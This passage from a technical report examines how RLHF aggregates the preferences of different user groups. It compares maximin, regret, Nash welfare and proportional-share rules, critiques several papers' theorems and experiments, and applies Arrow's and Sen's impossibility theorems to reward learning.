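A large β again means a weak KL penalty. D is an upper limit on the size of the features, λ measures how well the features distinguish responses in every direction, and L is a constant that depends on the training objective. The distance between two groups is the difference between their choice probabilities. ε measures how distinctive group u is, and equals the distance between u and some other group j minus the largest distance between j and any group other than u. The bound rises as group u becomes smaller or more distinctive.

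The theorem is weaker than it looks. The proof sketch bounds the gap by the square of an error proportional to ε × (1 − w_u), so it seems to support only a smaller bound, with that product squared. The theorem also requires ε to be positive. In the example, every pair of groups disagrees on four of the six comparisons, so no group is more distinctive than the others. ε is therefore zero, and the theorem does not apply even though the groups conflict. Finally, the gap compares the RLHF policy with one designed for a single group. When groups want different things, no shared policy, including the maximin policy, can close that gap for all of them.

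Chakraborty and colleagues learn the groups' rewards with *expectation-maximization* (EM), a method for data whose groups are unlabelled. Developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. They assign each user to the model that makes that user's recorded choices most probable, refit each model to its assigned users, and repeat until the assignments settle. This works only if the groups are distinct enough to find. They then train the policy by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the policy to raise that group's reward.

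The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Eighty percent of the simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. But the two groups hardly conflicted, since each was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted, and a short, positive review suited both.

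The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, and three datasets in which GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different preferences. EM assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on equal numbers of users from each group, it correctly predicted 70 percent of the second group's choices. With ten times as many users from the first group as from the second, that figure fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing.

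GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, once from each group's point of view. The table shows how often the trained model won, averaged over the three datasets.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, users 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, users 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
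| One reward model, users 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF helped the second group with almost no loss to the first. However, its reward models were trained on data from evenly divided users, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. The second group's advantage there is about four points, which could be chance with so few prompts. The experiment also doesn't show how well the method works when the minority supplies only a small part of the data.

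### A group that no answer satisfies

Maximin can give a tiny group control over the policy. Suppose 1 percent of parents dislike all chatbot advice about their children. The flat no is worth 0.2 to them and every other answer is worth nothing. At x = 0.3, adding this group raises the maximin policy's probability of giving the flat no from 33 percent to 78 percent, because no other answer helps them. The expected utility of groups B and C falls from 0.367 to 0.155.

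Minimum-maximum regret avoids this. The new group's ideal is worth only 0.2, so its regret cannot exceed 0.2. The other groups' regrets are about 0.63, so the policy remains an equal lottery over a, b and c. However, a group with little to gain on the chosen scale gets no protection.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) adapt EM to DPO to find types of annotators and train a model for each type. They then use this criterion, minimum-maximum regret, to combine the models into a single policy. The largest remaining regret is a guaranteed limit on how far the policy falls short of any type's ideal.

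### Little data about small groups

Maximin ignores group shares when it chooses a policy, but developers must learn each group's reward from data, and a small group usually supplies less of it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. As the minority shrank, MaxMin-RLHF served it worse, and the minority needed about 20 percent of the data before its results approached the majority's. This happens because MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward only to that group's comparisons. With N_u comparisons, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√N_u, so a group with a hundredth of the data has about ten times the error. Training then optimizes the policy for the worst-off group using a poor estimate of what that group wants.

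Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the error by assuming that groups value some of the same traits. They model each group's reward as a mixture of a few shared traits, learn the traits from everyone's comparisons, and learn separate mixing weights for each group. They then train the policy with the maximin target as before.

They tested this on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. In the film test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In the mathematics test, both groups cared somewhat about correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority long, step-by-step ones. The table shows the minority's average score. Training with the true rewards instead of learned ones gave 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

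| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing traits helped very small minorities in both tests. In mathematics, where the groups conflicted more, it did worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reached 15 percent, perhaps because a few shared traits could not capture what set the minority apart. The MaxMin-RLHF scores for mathematics fluctuate as the minority grows, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

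Mukherjee and colleagues also claim that with shared traits, every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, but this cannot be true for every group. If a group supplied no comparisons, other people's data could reveal the shared traits but not how this group weighs them.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, derive a bound that keeps these two parts separate. They assume that developers know which group each comparison comes from. With M groups, n comparisons from each, d features and r shared traits, each group's error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

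√[(r² + d × r² × log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

The middle term comes from learning the traits, and it shrinks as the number of groups grows. The r² term comes from learning each group's own weights, and adding groups does not reduce it. If the groups supply different amounts of data, n is the smallest amount, so the group with the least data still limits the guarantee.

Zhong and colleagues score each candidate policy by the worst rewards that are still plausible given the data, which prevents a policy from being chosen because of an overestimate. They prove that the loss of welfare shrinks at the same rate for the utilitarian sum, Nash welfare and maximin, so their guarantees give no statistical reason to prefer one of the three.

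A simulation with 24 groups compared this method with pooling everyone's comparisons. As the data grew, the method's Nash welfare came close to the optimum, but the pooled reward model's remained well short of it. This is because pooling can hide a compromise. For example, if half the users rank three answers P, Q, R and the other half rank them R, Q, P, every pooled comparison is a tie, so the pooled data can't identify Q as the compromise.

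Two assumptions in this work affect small groups. The first is that every group has the same weight, whatever its size. With equal weights, maximizing Nash welfare in the example gives the maximin policy, an equal lottery over a, b and c when x is below 0.367. But equal weights also let a group gain influence under Nash welfare by splitting. If group A were divided into two groups with the same preferences, A would count twice under Nash welfare, while the maximin policy would not change.

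The second assumption is that the policy always gives the same answer to a prompt. Nash welfare and maximin would then both choose d at every x, because answers a, b and c each leave one group with a utility of zero. They would choose d even when x is low enough to make it inefficient.

### Between the average and the minimum

Maximin training follows one group at a time and ignores what the others could tell the developers. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, use the rewards of all groups but give more weight to those that have done badly so far. Each group keeps its preference data private and sends only rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the server that trains the model. The server keeps a running average h_g of each group's past rewards and sets the group's weight in proportion to

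exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1).

A group whose running average is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. The formula that combines the rewards is close to a weighted average, but the server switches to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal.

Srewa and colleagues trained three small models to predict how different groups answer survey questions. A group's reward measured how close the prediction came to that group's distribution of answers, as estimated by another model. The table shows the score of the worst-served group.

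| Groups and model | Plain average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| US demographic groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| US demographic groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.841 |

In three of the five rows, training on the minimum left the worst-served group slightly worse off than training on the average. The target that looks best for that group in theory can evidently give it a worse result, possibly because using one group's reward at a time makes training less stable.

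APPA did not always score highest. With Qwen3-0.6B and US groups, training on the minimum gave a higher average score than APPA, 0.823 compared with 0.780. In another test, where the models had to rank answers by popularity, APPA had its largest gain over plain averaging, raising the worst-served country's score by 28 percent with Gemma-2-2B. But for two of the three models, the worst-served US group scored higher before reinforcement learning than after any of the three methods.

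These experiments provide little evidence about small groups as such, because every group had the same weight. They concern groups whose answers are hard to predict. The US groups also overlap, since the same person can be male, Protestant and Republican, so their shares don't add up to one.

APPA and its minimum baseline also combine the groups' rewards separately for each response. In the example, taking the minimum would give a, b and c a score of zero because each is some group's last choice, so the policy would always give d. MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' average rewards over many responses, so it can compensate groups by varying the answers.

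### Rewards have no common scale

Welfare functions compare or combine utilities across groups, but rewards learned from pairwise comparisons do not share a scale across groups. The more consistently a group chooses, the further apart its Bradley-Terry scores are. A group that favours one answer over another 95 percent of the time gets a score difference about three times as large as a group that does so 73 percent of the time, but its members don't necessarily care three times as much. The zero point of each group's scores is also arbitrary.

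Multiplying one group's rewards by a constant or adding a constant to them can change the policy. The table shows group C's expected utility at x = 0.3, on the original scale, if developers triple C's rewards or add 1 to them before applying each rule.

| Target | Original rewards | C's rewards tripled | 1 added to C's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Nash welfare | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
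| Maximin | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Minimum-maximum regret | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Tripling group C's rewards helps C under the utilitarian sum and under regret, because its gains and losses now look larger. It hurts C under maximin, because C now looks better off than the other groups. The ranking of policies under Nash welfare doesn't change, because multiplying one group's utilities by a constant multiplies the welfare of every policy by the same factor.

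Adding a constant to group C's utilities doesn't change how the utilitarian sum or regret ranks policies, because those rankings depend only on differences between policies. But it makes C look well off under Nash welfare and maximin, so under those rules C almost never gets anything it wants. Zhong and colleagues explain that, within a standard family of welfare functions that includes the utilitarian sum, Nash welfare and maximin, only Nash welfare is unaffected by rescaling each group's utilities separately, and only the utilitarian sum is unaffected by shifting each group's zero point separately, so no function in the family is unaffected by both.

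Adding the same constant to every group's reward can still change the policy that maximizes Nash welfare. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they add such a constant to keep all utilities positive, as Nash welfare requires. At x = 0.4, the Nash optimum in the example gives the trial 71 percent of the time, and group C's expected utility is 0.30. If developers add 1 to every reward, the optimum gives option a 65 percent of the time, option b 35 percent and the trial never. Group C's expected utility falls to about 0.06, although nobody's preferences have changed. As the constant grows, Nash welfare behaves more like the utilitarian sum.

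The arbitrary zero also undermines a result about how much data maximin needs. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that the group with the lowest reward is always the one whose ideal policy is the most random, and they use this to calculate how many comparisons it takes to identify the worst-off group. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can stop it from having the lowest reward without changing its ideal policy. The claim can hold only if something else fixes the zero for every group.

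### Measuring each group against itself

Bargaining theory deals with the same problem, because negotiators rarely have a common scale of utility either. It usually measures each party's gains from a *disagreement point*, the outcome if negotiations fail. Zhong and colleagues describe a *Nash bargaining* version of their target, which multiplies the groups' gains over that point instead of their utilities. Shifting the zero of a group's utility scale then has no effect, because the shift cancels out when the gain is calculated.

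Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose another normalization for models that make predictions about several populations. Applied to a policy p and a baseline policy p0, a group's *relative improvement* is

(u_g(p) − u_g(p0)) / (u_g* − u_g(p0)).

This is the fraction of the possible gain over the baseline that the group receives. Maximizing the smallest fraction gives the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky introduced in 1975. The scale and zero point of a group's rewards cancel out. If each group's baseline is its last choice, group C's expected utility in the example stays at 0.37 whether developers triple C's rewards or add 1 to them. The tiny group that dislikes chatbot advice also loses most of its power, because the rule now measures its gains against the small amount it could gain at most.

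Han and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. The baseline is to predict the average income, and using age could improve on it about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimum-maximum regret achieves 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers but makes predictions for white workers worse than the baseline by 74 percent of their possible improvement. Maximin relative improvement achieves 57 percent for both groups. Han and colleagues prove that maximin relative improvement never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, which minimum-maximum regret does not guarantee.

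For a language model, the starting model is an obvious baseline, but using it can preserve a bias the model already has. Suppose the starting model gives the flat no 70 percent of the time and each of the other answers 10 percent. At x = 0.3, the starting model is worth 0.74 to group A, 0.14 to B and 0.20 to C. B and C can gain almost nothing without harming A, so the best policy gives every group only about 1 percent of its possible gain and still gives the flat no 73 percent of the time. A developer who considers the starting model unfair would need a baseline that treats the groups equally, and comparisons cannot supply one.

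Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, instead measure each answer against the user's own favourite. In a dueling bandit problem, a system repeatedly shows two options and learns which one each user prefers. The paper defines an option's utility to a user as twice the probability that the user prefers it to their favourite. The favourite has utility 1, because it ties with itself, and an option the user never prefers to it has utility 0. The system then maximizes the product of all users' expected utilities.

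This method derives a common scale from comparisons alone, but it assigns users who choose consistently a utility of zero for everything except their favourite. In the example, the trial would have zero utility for every user, whatever the value of x, and Nash welfare would reduce to random dictatorship.

Learning these utilities also reduces welfare. To find out how much a user likes other options, the system has to keep showing that user's favourite, which may be useless to everyone else. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that in the worst case, the total loss of welfare grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) over T rounds. At that rate, eight times as many rounds bring four times the loss. With a single set of preferences, the loss can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T.

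None of these normalizations measures x. If a group's members choose their favourite over the trial 95 percent of the time, and the trial over their last choice just as often, a Bradley-Terry model places the trial halfway between the other two, whatever the value of x. To measure x, developers could ask users to choose between the trial for certain and a lottery between their favourite answer and their last choice. If a user is indifferent when the favourite has a 30 percent chance, x is 0.3 for that user.

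## Which fairness criteria cannot be combined?

A developer who had measured x would still have to choose between fairness criteria, because some require different policies for the same users. Two criteria are *incompatible* if there is at least one population for which no policy satisfies both. Incompatible criteria may therefore still allow the same responses to most prompts.

### Proportional shares and majority winners

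*Condorcet consistency* requires a policy to always give the Condorcet winner when one exists. Kim and colleagues prove that it is incompatible with population-proportional alignment (PPA), which guarantees each group's favourite answer a probability of at least α times the group's share of users, for some α above zero. The proof needs only two answers. If 60 percent of users prefer y and 40 percent prefer z, y is the Condorcet winner, so Condorcet consistency requires z to have a probability of zero, but PPA requires a positive probability of at least 0.4 × α.

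The argument works for any number of answers, as long as the Condorcet winner is not everybody's favourite. In the example of the 13-year-old's social media account, the Condorcet winner is the trial (d), which is nobody's favourite. A policy that always recommends the trial therefore denies all three groups any of their share.

A policy can still satisfy both criteria in part. Let w* be the share of users who like the Condorcet winner best. Under PPA, the other answers need a total probability of at least α × (1 − w*), so the Condorcet winner can have at most

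1 − α × (1 − w*).

If users split 51 to 49 between two answers and α is 0.5, the majority's answer can still appear 75.5 percent of the time. In the example, w* is zero, so the same α limits d to 50 percent.

PPA is compatible with the other axioms that Kim and colleagues adopt, because random dictatorship satisfies all of them along with PPA. The other axioms are a ranking-based form of efficiency, a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting, and *monotonicity*, which requires that moving an answer up in someone's ranking never lower its probability.

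### Proportional shares and efficiency

PPA is also incompatible with ex-ante Pareto efficiency. The proof below and the proofs about the core that follow it were worked out for this report and are not published theorems.

Suppose x is 0.6. Random dictatorship gives groups A, B and C expected utilities of 0.485, 0.370 and 0.245, while always answering d gives each group 0.6. Every other policy that satisfies PPA is also inefficient, because it must give each of a, b and c some probability. Let m be the smallest of these three probabilities, and suppose we move m from each of the three answers to d. Every group values a, b and c at 1, 0.1 and 0 in some order, so each group loses 1.1m and gains 3m × 0.6 = 1.8m. This leaves every group 0.7m better off.

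The exchange helps everyone when x is above 0.367 (3x > 1.1). Below that value, the conflict disappears in this example because random dictatorship is efficient. The three groups' utilities add up to 1.1 under any lottery over a, b and c, and to less under any policy that includes d. Helping one group without hurting another would require a total above 1.1, which no policy reaches.

The algorithm that Kim and colleagues use for comparison data does worse, because its policy is inefficient at every x except 0.367. The policy always gives all four answers some probability. Everyone would gain if it moved probability from a, b and c to d when x is above 0.367, and from d to a, b and c when x is below 0.367.

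This is consistent with their theorem that the algorithm is Pareto efficient, because their definition uses only rankings. If every user ranks y above z, the policy must give y at least as much probability as z. In the example, no answer is unanimously ranked above another, so every policy satisfies the definition. Even a fifty-fifty lottery between an answer and one that everybody likes less would satisfy it, although the algorithm never gives the worse answer.

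The same conflict arises whenever two groups, whatever their sizes, place no value on each other's favourite and both value a compromise at more than half as much as their own favourite. If each group values its favourite at 1, each loses 0.01 and gains more than 0.01 when one percentage point moves from each favourite to the compromise. Proportional shares are wasteful here because both groups would be better off with this change.

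### The core against three other criteria

A policy is in the core if no group of users could do better using only its own share of the probability. At x = 0.3, the core excludes the policies that three other criteria select.

| Criterion | Policy it selects | Utilities of A, B, C | Who blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | always d | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | A, which could get 0.45, and B, which could get 0.35 |
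| Maximin | a, b and c equally often | 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 | A, which could get 0.45 |
| Utilitarian sum | always a | 1, 0, 0.10 | B, which could get 0.35, and C, which could get 0.20 |

Each of the three criteria allows only one policy here, so none of them is compatible with the core.

The core is also incompatible with PPA. The coalition of all users controls all the probability, so it blocks any policy if another policy is better for everyone. Every policy in the core is therefore efficient, but no policy that satisfies PPA is efficient at x = 0.6. Condorcet consistency also conflicts with efficiency, because all three groups in the table do better under the maximin lottery than under a policy that always gives d. Among Condorcet consistency, PPA, efficiency and the core, the only compatible pair is efficiency and the core, and the policy with the highest Nash welfare satisfies both.

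In the example, x determines which criterion must be given up. When x is below 0.367, random dictatorship satisfies PPA, efficiency and the core, but not Condorcet consistency. When x is at least 0.45, always giving d satisfies Condorcet consistency, efficiency and the core, but not PPA. Between these values, always giving d is efficient, but group A blocks it. A developer who has only comparisons cannot tell which case applies.

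The next table compares the rules from earlier sections. "Yes" means a rule meets the criterion for every population, and each "no" comes with a case where it fails. Here, RLHF means reward training with a negligible penalty for leaving the starting model. The colour vote is the five-person election in which the Borda rule overturned an outright majority. The 60–40 vote is the one in which a minority vetoes the majority's favourite.

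| Rule | Condorcet consistency | PPA | Ex-ante efficiency | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (Borda) | no: colour vote | no: every x | no: x = 0.3 | no: x = 0.3 |
| Maximal lottery | yes | no: every x | no: x = 0.3 | no: x = 0.3 |
| Random dictatorship | no: every x | yes, α = 1 | no: x = 0.6 | no: x = 0.6 |
| Kim and colleagues' algorithm, β = 0 | no: every x | yes, α varies | no: x = 0.3 | no: x = 0.3 |
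| Nash welfare | no: x = 0.3 | no: x = 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian sum | no: x = 0.3 | no: x = 0.3 | yes | no: x = 0.3 |
| Maximin | no: x = 0.3 | no: x = 0.6 | yes, if ties go to an efficient policy | no: x = 0.3 |
| One answer from the proportional veto core | no: 60–40 vote | no: every x | no: x = 0.3 | no: x = 0.3 |

### Arrow's theorem

The best-known impossibility results in social choice theory are older and more general. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied two of them to RLHF, one by Kenneth Arrow and one by Amartya Sen.

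Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for ranking three or more answers can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimity, judge each pair separately and avoid making one person a dictator. A version with stronger assumptions has a proof only a few lines long. It assumes three groups of equal size and a rule that treats all groups alike and all answers alike.

Suppose the three groups rank the answers P, Q and R in the orders PQR, QRP and RPQ. Two groups prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. The rule has to treat these three splits the same way. If it follows the majority each time, the collective ranking is a cycle, and if it follows the minority each time, the ranking is a cycle in the other direction. The rule must therefore produce a tie whenever the groups split two to one.

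Now suppose two groups rank the answers P, Q, R and the third ranks them R, P, Q. The groups split two to one on P against R and on Q against R, so both pairs tie. For the ranking to be consistent, P and Q must then tie too. But all three groups prefer P to Q, so the rule violates unanimity. Arrow reached the same contradiction after replacing equal treatment with the much weaker assumption that nobody is a dictator.

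The Borda rule treats all raters equally, respects unanimity and always produces a consistent ranking. It violates only the condition that other answers must not affect how a pair is ordered, and it is debatable whether democracy requires this condition. The theorem does not go as far as Mishra's conclusion that no unique voting rule can train a model through RLHF while treating all raters equally. It does prove that every way of combining rankings violates at least one of these conditions, so two companies could choose different rules and train different models from raters with the same preferences. Mishra therefore proposes that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users.

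Arrow's theorem is about collective rankings, but a policy needs only a probability for each answer. Random dictatorship gives all users the same influence and never gives an answer that everyone ranks below another. Its probabilities also stay the same if developers remove an answer that nobody likes best. But lotteries do not resolve the conflicts between PPA, Condorcet consistency, efficiency and the core, because the proofs of those conflicts already allow every lottery.

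Utilities offer another way around Arrow's theorem if they share a common scale. The utilitarian sum ranks answers consistently, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and its order for two answers depends only on people's utilities for those two. To support such sums, Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. If the collective preference obeys the axioms of expected utility and is indifferent whenever every individual is, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, though the theorem does not determine the weights.

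Using utilities instead of rankings does not avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem if the groups' utilities have no common scale. If a group prefers y to z, a developer can rescale and shift its utilities to give y and z any two numbers, as long as y's is higher. A rule that is unaffected by such changes and judges each pair separately can therefore use only each group's order of y and z, as in Arrow's theorem.

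### Sen's theorem

Sen's theorem is about individual rights. In his example, if you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them, even if most of the community would rather see white. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each have one pair of options over which their own preference decides. Sen proved that no rule that works for every possible set of rankings can guarantee both minimal liberalism and respect for unanimous preferences.

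Mishra illustrates the theorem with two raters and three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. As printed, the example contains no contradiction, because neither rater's rights rule out output 2, and no unanimous preference can, since B ranks it first.

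The contradiction appears if B instead ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3. Suppose A's preference decides between 1 and 3, and B's between 2 and 3. A prefers 3 to 1, so A's right rules out 1. B prefers 2 to 3, so B's right rules out 3. Both raters prefer 1 to 2, so unanimity rules out 2, and no output remains.

A lottery cannot solve this, since it would have to draw one of the three forbidden outputs. More detailed utilities do not help either, because the proof uses only unanimous preferences and the two rights.

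It is less clear that Sen's theorem applies to a chatbot. The theorem concerns private choices, such as the colour of your walls, and an answer that every user receives is not private to any of them. If the model could answer each user differently, each person's protected choice could concern only their own answers, and the conflict would arise only if users also cared about what the model tells other people. Mishra nevertheless infers that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and recommends models aligned with particular groups. This is a much stronger claim than Sen's theorem, which shows only that some combinations of preferences make it impossible to respect two people's rights.

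### When one score cannot fit every comparison

A reward model adds a further constraint because it represents all preferences as differences between scores. Under Bradley-Terry, the difference between two scores equals the log odds of the choice, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of users who prefer the first answer. The differences cancel around any loop of three answers, so the log odds must add up to zero. Majority cycles always violate this condition, but sets of answers without a cycle can violate it too. In the example, the loop from d to a to b and back gives 0.20 + 0.62 − 0.62 = 0.20, so no scores can reproduce all three shares.

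*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines how this problem depends on the features from which a model calculates its scores. It measures how far the model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of users' choices, and divides this excess exactly into two parts:

- *Embedding loss* arises because the features fail to distinguish responses that users do distinguish.
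- *Agreement cost* arises because no set of scores fits the remaining comparisons.

In the paper's main example, three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the votes. If the features give two of the answers the same description, those two must have the same score, so the model predicts an even split between them although the true split is two to one. If the features distinguish all three, the scores still cannot match the votes, because the log odds around the loop add up to 3 × log 2, or about 2.08, while score differences around a loop must add up to zero. In both cases the best available scores predict an even split for every pair, so the total excess loss is the same, and better features only turn embedding loss into agreement cost.

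The paper proves a lower bound on the excess loss. As the features become richer, one term in this bound falls while a bound on the other rises. The paper concludes that features of intermediate richness may work best. In tests on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

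But the theory assumes that richer features preserve every distinction the poorer ones made. A model with richer features could therefore reproduce any scores the poorer ones allowed, so its best possible total loss cannot be higher. The minimum at intermediate richness probably comes from imperfect fitting or from the theory's limits on score differences, rather than from the conflict between users.

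This tradeoff concerns prediction, not fairness. If a model's features did not distinguish a flat no from a yes, its agreement cost on that pair would be zero because the model could not represent the disagreement. It would also treat the two answers as interchangeable, even though users strongly disagree about them. A low agreement cost is therefore not evidence that a policy treats the groups fairly.

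### How much welfare can random dictatorship lose?

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model of repeated choices between two actions, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total welfare. They measure welfare as the gain over tossing a coin for every choice. The theorem requires at least two independent dimensions of choice and more than one person who counts towards total welfare.

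For example, a developer must decide whether a chatbot uses emojis and whether it gives long answers. Ann wants both and Ben wants neither, but Ann cares slightly more about emojis and Ben slightly more about length.

| Person | Value of emojis over none | Value of long answers over short |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Ben | −0.9 | −1.1 |

Random dictatorship gives Ann everything she wants half the time and Ben everything he wants the other half. Their gains and losses cancel, so neither does better than with coin tosses. If the chatbot always uses emojis and gives short answers, each of them gains 0.1 over coin tosses. Random dictatorship therefore achieves none of this gain, although each person would accept a loss on one issue to win on the other.

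The size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline. Ann's worst outcome, a chatbot with short answers and no emojis, is 1 below the coin toss. Measured from that outcome, random dictatorship gives her 1 and the compromise gives her 1.1, so the first is 91 percent of the second. The same is true of Ben. Random dictatorship can miss every improvement over coin tosses, as the theorem shows, but it does not always leave people close to their worst outcome.

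Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss has an upper limit, which falls as people's preferences move closer to the average. They calculated the loss for real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving-car dilemmas and language model responses. In these datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction but differed in how strongly they felt. Random dictatorship loses little welfare under such conditions, so these two datasets provide little evidence about questions on which groups want opposite answers.

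### The "alignment trilemma"

In the position paper *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue for an "alignment trilemma": no RLHF system can be representative, robust and computationally tractable at once. This claim does not have the same standing as the theorems above, although it sounds similar.

Their definition of representativeness places no condition on how a policy treats minorities, which is the main difficulty for fairness. A policy counts as representative if the developers' estimate of its average value across the population is within ε of the true average. A policy that always gives the flat no at x = 0.3 would pass as long as the developers correctly estimated its average utility of 0.47, even though group B gets nothing from it.

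Estimating that average for a single policy is not especially hard either. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, surveying about 18,400 randomly chosen people gives an estimate within 0.01 of the true average with at least 95 percent probability, however large the population is. The difficulty would have to come from searching over policies or from robustness, which Sahoo and colleagues define as acceptable performance under shifting conditions and attacks. They claim that the required computation grows exponentially with the number of context dimensions. However, they state the trilemma informally and acknowledge that their "complexity sketches" rely on worst-case reasoning, which may overstate the computation needed in particular settings.

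The trilemma is better read as a hypothesis about engineering resources. Covering more people and more threats at once plausibly takes a lot of resources, and the paper sensibly recommends that teams document which aim they have relaxed. But the trilemma does not show that any two of the fairness criteria in the table are incompatible, and the incompatibilities between those criteria would remain even with unlimited computation.

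### Satisfying criteria approximately

Developers can accept a weaker form of one criterion to keep most of another. For example, at x = 0.6, a policy that follows random dictatorship a fraction α of the time and otherwise gives the trial satisfies PPA at level α.

| α | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
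| 1 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

A small guarantee does little harm, but the smallest group loses the most from it. Group C's favourite gets only a fifth of the probability that goes to favourites, while C loses the trial as often as everyone else. A developer who wants to protect small groups when a good compromise exists should therefore hesitate before raising α.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest maximizing total welfare while guaranteeing each person or group a minimum. They prove that this is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum that gives extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below their minimum. In the example at x = 0.3, suppose each group's minimum utility equals its share of the users, which is 0.45 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.20 for C. The best policy then chooses a 52 percent of the time, b 34 percent and c 15 percent. Groups B and C get exactly their minimum, and average utility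 falls from 0.47 to 0.41. In the equivalent weighted sum, the extra weight raises B and C to the same weight as A, 0.45.

No single group blocks this policy, but B and C together do. If they split their combined 55 percent of the probability 60 to 40 between b and c, B gets 0.352 and C gets 0.22. Minimums for single groups are therefore weaker than the core. These minimums also require utilities with a common scale and a meaningful zero.

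In the language model data from 2,387 annotators, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the utilitarian optimum, RLHF and random dictatorship all left some people worse off than coin tosses would. Guaranteed minimums removed these losses but lowered average welfare somewhat. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people, because doing so greatly reduced everyone else's welfare.

### Tuning between two criteria

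In ordinary RLHF, the parameter β determines where the policy falls between proportional shares and majority rule. When there are two answers and the starting model gives them equally often, the policy matches the users' split at β = 1 and moves towards the majority's answer as β grows. For their model of two-way choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if training and deployment involve the same mix of choices, RLHF without further optimization has the same average effect on everyone as letting a randomly chosen labeller decide each time. With more than two answers, the policy no longer matches the split in users' favourites. In the example, the trial is the most common answer at β = 1, although nobody likes it best.

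Kim and colleagues built a similar dial, also called β, into their algorithm. They prove that a Condorcet winner gets a probability of at least q among M answers if

β ≥ log[(M − 1) × q / (2 × (1 − q))] / (u − 0.5),

where u is the winner's result against its strongest opponent. To give the trial 90 percent in the example, the formula calls for β = 52, though 21 is actually enough. The required β rises steeply when the winner's majority is narrow, because u − 0.5 is then close to zero.

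Adjusting β can leave small groups with very little. At β = 21, group C's favourite gets only 0.1 percent of C's share. A simple mixture protects small groups much better. If the policy uses the algorithm's β = 0 version 15.5 percent of the time and otherwise gives the trial, the trial still gets 90 percent of the probability, but every group gets 10 percent of its share. However, most of the mixture's probability jumps from one answer to another when the Condorcet winner changes, whereas adjusting β makes that change gradual. A developer therefore has to weigh protection for small groups against stability near ties.

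### Restricting the preferences

Impossibility theorems often assume that people can hold any preferences. Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds when everyone's preferences follow a single scale, such as strict to permissive, because majority preferences then cannot form a cycle, ties aside.

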